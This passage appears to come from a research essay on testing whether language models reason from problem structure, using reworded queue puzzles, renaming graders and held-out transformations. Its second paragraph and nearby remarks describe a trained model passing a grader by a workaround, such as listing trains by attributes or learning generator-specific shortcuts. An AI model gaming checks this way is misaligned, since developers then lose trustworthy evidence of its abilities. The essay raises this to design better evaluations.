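An isomorph is informative partly because the model hasn't practised converting one form into the other. A model trained on thousands of reworded queues could learn to turn "Bob is behind Amy" into "Amy is in front of Bob" and then solve the problem as usual. This skill is useful, but it makes the two answers agree whatever method the model uses after the conversion. High agreement would then be much weaker evidence that the model works from the structure of the problem.

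The same applies to the renaming grader. A model that gets no reward for listing trains by name might instead list them by their attributes, and those lists would pass the renaming check. Developers who train with this grader therefore need a different check for whether the model is stating real rules.

New problems don't solve this difficulty if they use the same transformations. Jiang and Zhai warn that repeated training against a known problem generator can encourage strategies that work only on that generator's problems. The tester has to keep entire types of transformation out of training. How much a good result shows about general competence depends on what was new to the model.

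| What is new in the test | What a trained model could still rely on |
|---|---|
| Only the problems | A learned way of undoing each rewording |
| The words for the relation | The same method, applied to new words |
| The kind of rewording | A clue that survives every rewording, such as the sentence about the end of the queue |
| The subject matter | Practice with the format of the task and its answers |

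Jiang and Zhai tested their model on words left out of its reinforcement learning, but the test used the same kinds of rewording as the training, namely reversed comparisons and shuffled sentences. The rise to 83.5% therefore shows that the training carried over to new vocabulary, but not that the model would cope with a new kind of rewording. Negation would be a good next test because it reduced agreement in all four models the researchers tried it on. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement fell to 60.2%, compared with 75.2% for ordinary rewording.

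In a 2025 study, Helff and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on the tasks about trains, then tested it on similar tasks about classifying houses, which they had left out of training. Its score on the house tasks rose from 10.3% to 42.3%, so something evidently carried over. Part of it may have been the ability to write a rule correctly, since the share of its answers to the train tasks that were valid rules rose from 80% to 100%.

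Held-out transformations lose their value as a test once they influence training. Jiang and Zhai ran their reinforcement learning twice and reported the run with the higher average invariance on the twelve held-out kinds of ordering. Choosing between only two runs probably made little difference. A developer who compared hundreds of runs this way would in effect be training on the held-out set, and would need another held-out set for the final test.

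That final test should include near-miss versions, because a model rewarded whenever its answers to similar texts match may learn to overlook small changes that matter, such as a street that has become two-way.
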